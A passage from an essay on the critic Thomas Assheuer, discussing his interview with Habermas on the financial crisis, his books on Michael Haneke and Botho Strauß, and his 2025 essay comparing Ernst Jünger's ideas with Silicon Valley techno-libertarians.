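Habermas's own proposal rests on a historical pattern. Expanding markets dissolve old ties of solidarity, which also frees individuals, and law then rebuilds those ties within a wider framework. Early modern states did this when they brought the medieval estates into parliaments or under absolute monarchs. The constitutional revolutions of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries did it again, as did the welfare legislation of the twentieth. Because markets had since outgrown the nation state, Habermas expected the next step to be a constitution for international society. Assheuer called this an "optimistic scenario". Its weak point is that each earlier step relied on a state to pass and enforce the laws, and there is no world state to do so.

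Habermas hoped that the European Union would provide part of what was missing, but he did not share in the praise for its handling of the crisis. Its three most powerful governments had coordinated their national measures in the old diplomatic style, and then each country had gone its own way. He blamed the design of the Union, in which Brussels and the European court enforce economic freedoms while the member states bear the social costs. He wanted a smaller group of countries to integrate first, starting with the eurozone economic government that French President Nicolas Sarkozy had proposed, and then moving on to foreign policy. He thought governments could no longer agree on such steps without involving their populations.

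Assheuer objected that not even the Social Democrats supported this. Habermas replied that social democratic parties across Europe were under severe pressure and would gain room to act if they broke out of the cage of the nation state. When the euro crisis began a year later, heads of government again made most of the decisions, which supports his diagnosis more than his hopes. Assheuer's last questions were about the United States, which he called the draught horse of Habermas's new world order. Habermas said there was no other draught horse. When Assheuer suggested that self-described realists would laugh at him, Habermas answered that he knew how much there was to be said against his view.

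Assheuer's twenty questions are well informed. He is often sceptical about whether Habermas's aims are achievable, but he never seriously challenges the aims themselves. An economist would have pressed much harder on what regulation costs and whether governments had helped to cause the crisis by encouraging home loans. Interviewers often share the outlook of the people they admire, though anyone who believed Sloterdijk's story of 1999, in which Habermas directed his friends in the press, could point to Assheuer's sympathy as support.

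The journal Fordulat printed a Hungarian version of the text, *A csőd után*, and the Macau Ricci Institute published a Chinese one, *破产后的生活* (Habermas and Assheuer, 2009). The Pontificia Universidad Javeriana in Colombia published a second Spanish translation, *Después de la bancarrota* (2009), and the catalogue entry for that translation lists Assheuer as the main author. Habermas died in March 2026, aged 96 (Dege and Braun, 2026).

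### Conversations with Michael Haneke

Assheuer's other long conversation of 2008 was with the film director Michael Haneke. *Michael Haneke* (Haneke and Assheuer, 2008) is a 177-page pocket-sized book from Alexander Verlag in Berlin, in the series "Nahaufnahme" ("close-up"), with a list of the director's works at the end. Haneke, an Austrian born in 1942, had by then made *Funny Games* (1997), in which two polite young men torture a family and one of them turns to the camera as if the viewer were an accomplice. In his *Caché* (2005), a couple in Paris receive surveillance tapes of their own house.

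These films would naturally interest a critic who wrote about both philosophy and cinema. Sloterdijk had argued at Elmau that violent entertainment was bringing back the Roman arena, and Haneke makes audiences uncomfortable about wanting to watch such violence. The book also reached film scholars, and Katharina Müller reviewed it in the journal rezens.tfm four years after it came out, under the title *Michael Haneke/Thomas Assheuer* (Müller, 2012).

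### *Tragik der Freiheit*

*Tragik der Freiheit* ("The Tragedy of Freedom"), published by transcript in Bielefeld in 2014, is Assheuer's longest treatment of a single author, Botho Strauß. In 1993 he had called Strauß's essay "Anschwellender Bocksgesang" a break in post-war history. In the book, Assheuer does not withdraw his objections to Strauß's right-wing conservative essays, but he argues that the early plays and stories contain a diagnosis of the age that has become relevant again.

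The subtitle, "From Remscheid to Ithaca", refers to two plays by Strauß. Remscheid, an industrial town in western Germany, is the home of Lotte, the heroine of *Groß und klein* (1978). Her husband has left her, and she goes from door to door looking for someone who will let her in. People talk to her, some at length, but hardly anyone connects with her. *Ithaka* (1996) is Strauß's version of the end of the *Odyssey*, in which the king comes home, kills the suitors who have been living off his estate and restores order. The subtitle therefore describes a move from a free society in which people cannot connect with one another to a ruler who ends the disorder by force.

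The rest of the subtitle, "radicalised critique of language", suggests how Assheuer connects the two. In this reading, Strauß began by showing how empty talk had become in a liberal society and ended by doubting that a liberal society could produce anything else. The order of the chapters fits this reading. The first two parts, on the theatre and on the stories and novels, take up about half of the book's 274 pages, and the second is titled "The German Misery". The book then moves to "Poetry as Religion", to a part on tragedies without the tragic, set in the "no man's garden" of liberalism, and finally to "Beyond Liberalism".

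Assheuer's thesis depends on separating Strauß's diagnosis from his cure. A reader can recognise Lotte's loneliness without wanting Odysseus to come home armed. But if the late work only radicalises the early work, the diagnosis and the cure may be harder to separate. Perhaps the plays show loneliness as they do because Strauß already believed that free people cannot create binding ties for themselves. An admirer of Habermas would have to reject that belief, since Habermas holds that people can create such ties by arguing with one another as equals. Assheuer could reply that a playwright may be right about what is missing and wrong about why. That seems the better position, and Lotte's story works on stage whatever theory of society informs it.

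The book also weakens Theisohn's complaint that the critics of 1993 stayed outside Strauß's thinking. That may be true of what Assheuer wrote at the time, but he later followed this thinking through forty years of work. One reviewer wrote that no scholar before Assheuer had traced it so patiently and knowledgeably, although the publisher chose that review to quote.

### Ernst Jünger and Silicon Valley

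The publisher's profile for *Tragik der Freiheit* is also the latest source for Assheuer's post at Die Zeit. He would have reached the standard German retirement age around 2021, and it is unclear whether he is still on the staff. But in December 2025 he published a long essay in Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, a left-wing monthly whose editors included Habermas.

In *Faschismus als Endsieg der Evolution?* ("Fascism as the Final Victory of Evolution?"), Assheuer (2025) asked what American technology billionaires and German ethnic nationalists could have in common. Elon Musk had taken a liking to the AfD, the far-right party in the German parliament, and German ethnic nationalists admired the billionaires in return. Yet the Americans want a minimal state and rockets to the stars, while the Germans want a mighty state and native soil, and some of them look to Moscow. Assheuer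 cited Dimitrios Kisoudis, an adviser to the AfD's co-leader Tino Chrupalla, who sees power and religion already united in Vladimir Putin's Russia. Both camps hate the "old system", but Assheuer did not think that a common enemy fully explained their mutual admiration.

He noticed that the European Right was also becoming interested in the future. In Italy, people close to Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni had promoted lavish exhibitions on Futurism, the early twentieth-century movement whose leader, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, glorified machines and war. Assheuer suspects that they want a connection to Silicon Valley and a vision of technology that the Right otherwise lacks. Curtis Yarvin, an American blogger and self-declared monarchist, has already offered to curate the American pavilion at the Venice Biennale.

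The essay centres on Ernst Jünger, a writer of the Conservative Revolution. Assheuer calls his futurism, "with some exaggeration", the missing link between the European Right and the American cyberlibertarians. He relies mostly on Jünger's 1932 book *Der Arbeiter* ("The Worker"). Jünger's worker is his ideal soldier carried over into civilian life, a "type" who does not ask for peace and security and finds the deepest happiness in being sacrificed. In the book, technology mobilises everything, liberal society decays, and people grow together with their machines until they use them as unthinkingly as an animal uses its organs.

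Jünger could welcome this because he regarded technology as the expression of a hidden power. He wrote that nature and technology are not opposites, and that if people feel they are, something is wrong with their lives. Assheuer translates the hidden power into modern terms as evolution. In Assheuer's reading, if one force produces both human beings and machines, the difference between what grows and what is made is an illusion, and evolution is heading towards the fusion of the two. Jünger's own example of fusion was a Japanese torpedo with a man inside to steer it, but the idea is close to transhumanism, the view that technology should be used to overcome human biological limits.

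This argument connects the essay to the dispute of 1999. Habermas had based part of his case against genetic enhancement on the difference between the grown and the made. In "Das Zarathustra-Projekt", Assheuer had quoted Sloterdijk's advice to give up the "old European" view of the world. He now applies the same phrase to the distinctions that Jünger's theory would abolish. He again objects on political grounds, arguing that people who present an invention as a gift of evolution no longer have to justify it, so the public loses its say. He calls the result a halved modernity, in which people worship modern technology but despise modern democracy.

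He finds this attitude in Marc Andreessen, the software investor who endorses competition in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 "because we believe in evolution". Andreessen quotes Marinetti and attacks terms such as "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "precautionary principle". Peter Thiel, the investor behind PayPal and Palantir, has called liberal America an ancien régime. In Assheuer's account, Thiel fears panic about nuclear war or the climate more than the dangers themselves, because panic could lead people to accept a world state that stifles technology. Thiel calls this the work of the Antichrist and sees early forms of such a state in the United Nations and the European Union. Yarvin says he does not "believe in voting at all".

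There is good evidence that Musk and Thiel share an attitude with Jünger, but little that they got it from him. Musk has recommended *In Stahlgewittern*, Jünger's war diary. Assheuer says that *Der Arbeiter* would suit Musk much better, which concedes that Musk has not cited it, yet he then says that Musk thinks "exactly" as Jünger did. He also gives no source for his claim that the distant goal of Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company, is a divine superintelligence that will bring eternal life. Thiel, like Jünger, scorns "peace and security", and Assheuer takes this as a sign of 1920s fever. But Thiel got the phrase from the Bible, where Paul warns the Thessalonians that destruction will come just when people are saying it.

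A larger difficulty for the comparison is that Jünger wanted the individual to disappear. Andreessen counts the free-market economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman among his patron saints, and he promises abundance to anyone with a laptop and a positive attitude. Jünger would have despised this commercial outlook. Assheuer could answer that the important similarity is their demand for submission to technology, whatever reward they offer. This saves the comparison but makes Jünger less necessary to it, since many people who never read him, including many Marxists, have also believed that the triumph of machines was historically inevitable. The essay works better as a description of a recurring argument than as a history of influence.

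Jünger thought that frightened masses needed myths to reconcile them to their machines. Assheuer credits Strauß, who admired Jünger immensely, with adapting this programme to the digital revolution. Like Jünger, Strauß sees an invisible spirit at work in new technology, and he declares the ancient opposition of mind and matter overcome. In 1993 he had set myth against a society absorbed in its television screens, but in the writings Assheuer quotes here, he treats machines as part of the myth.
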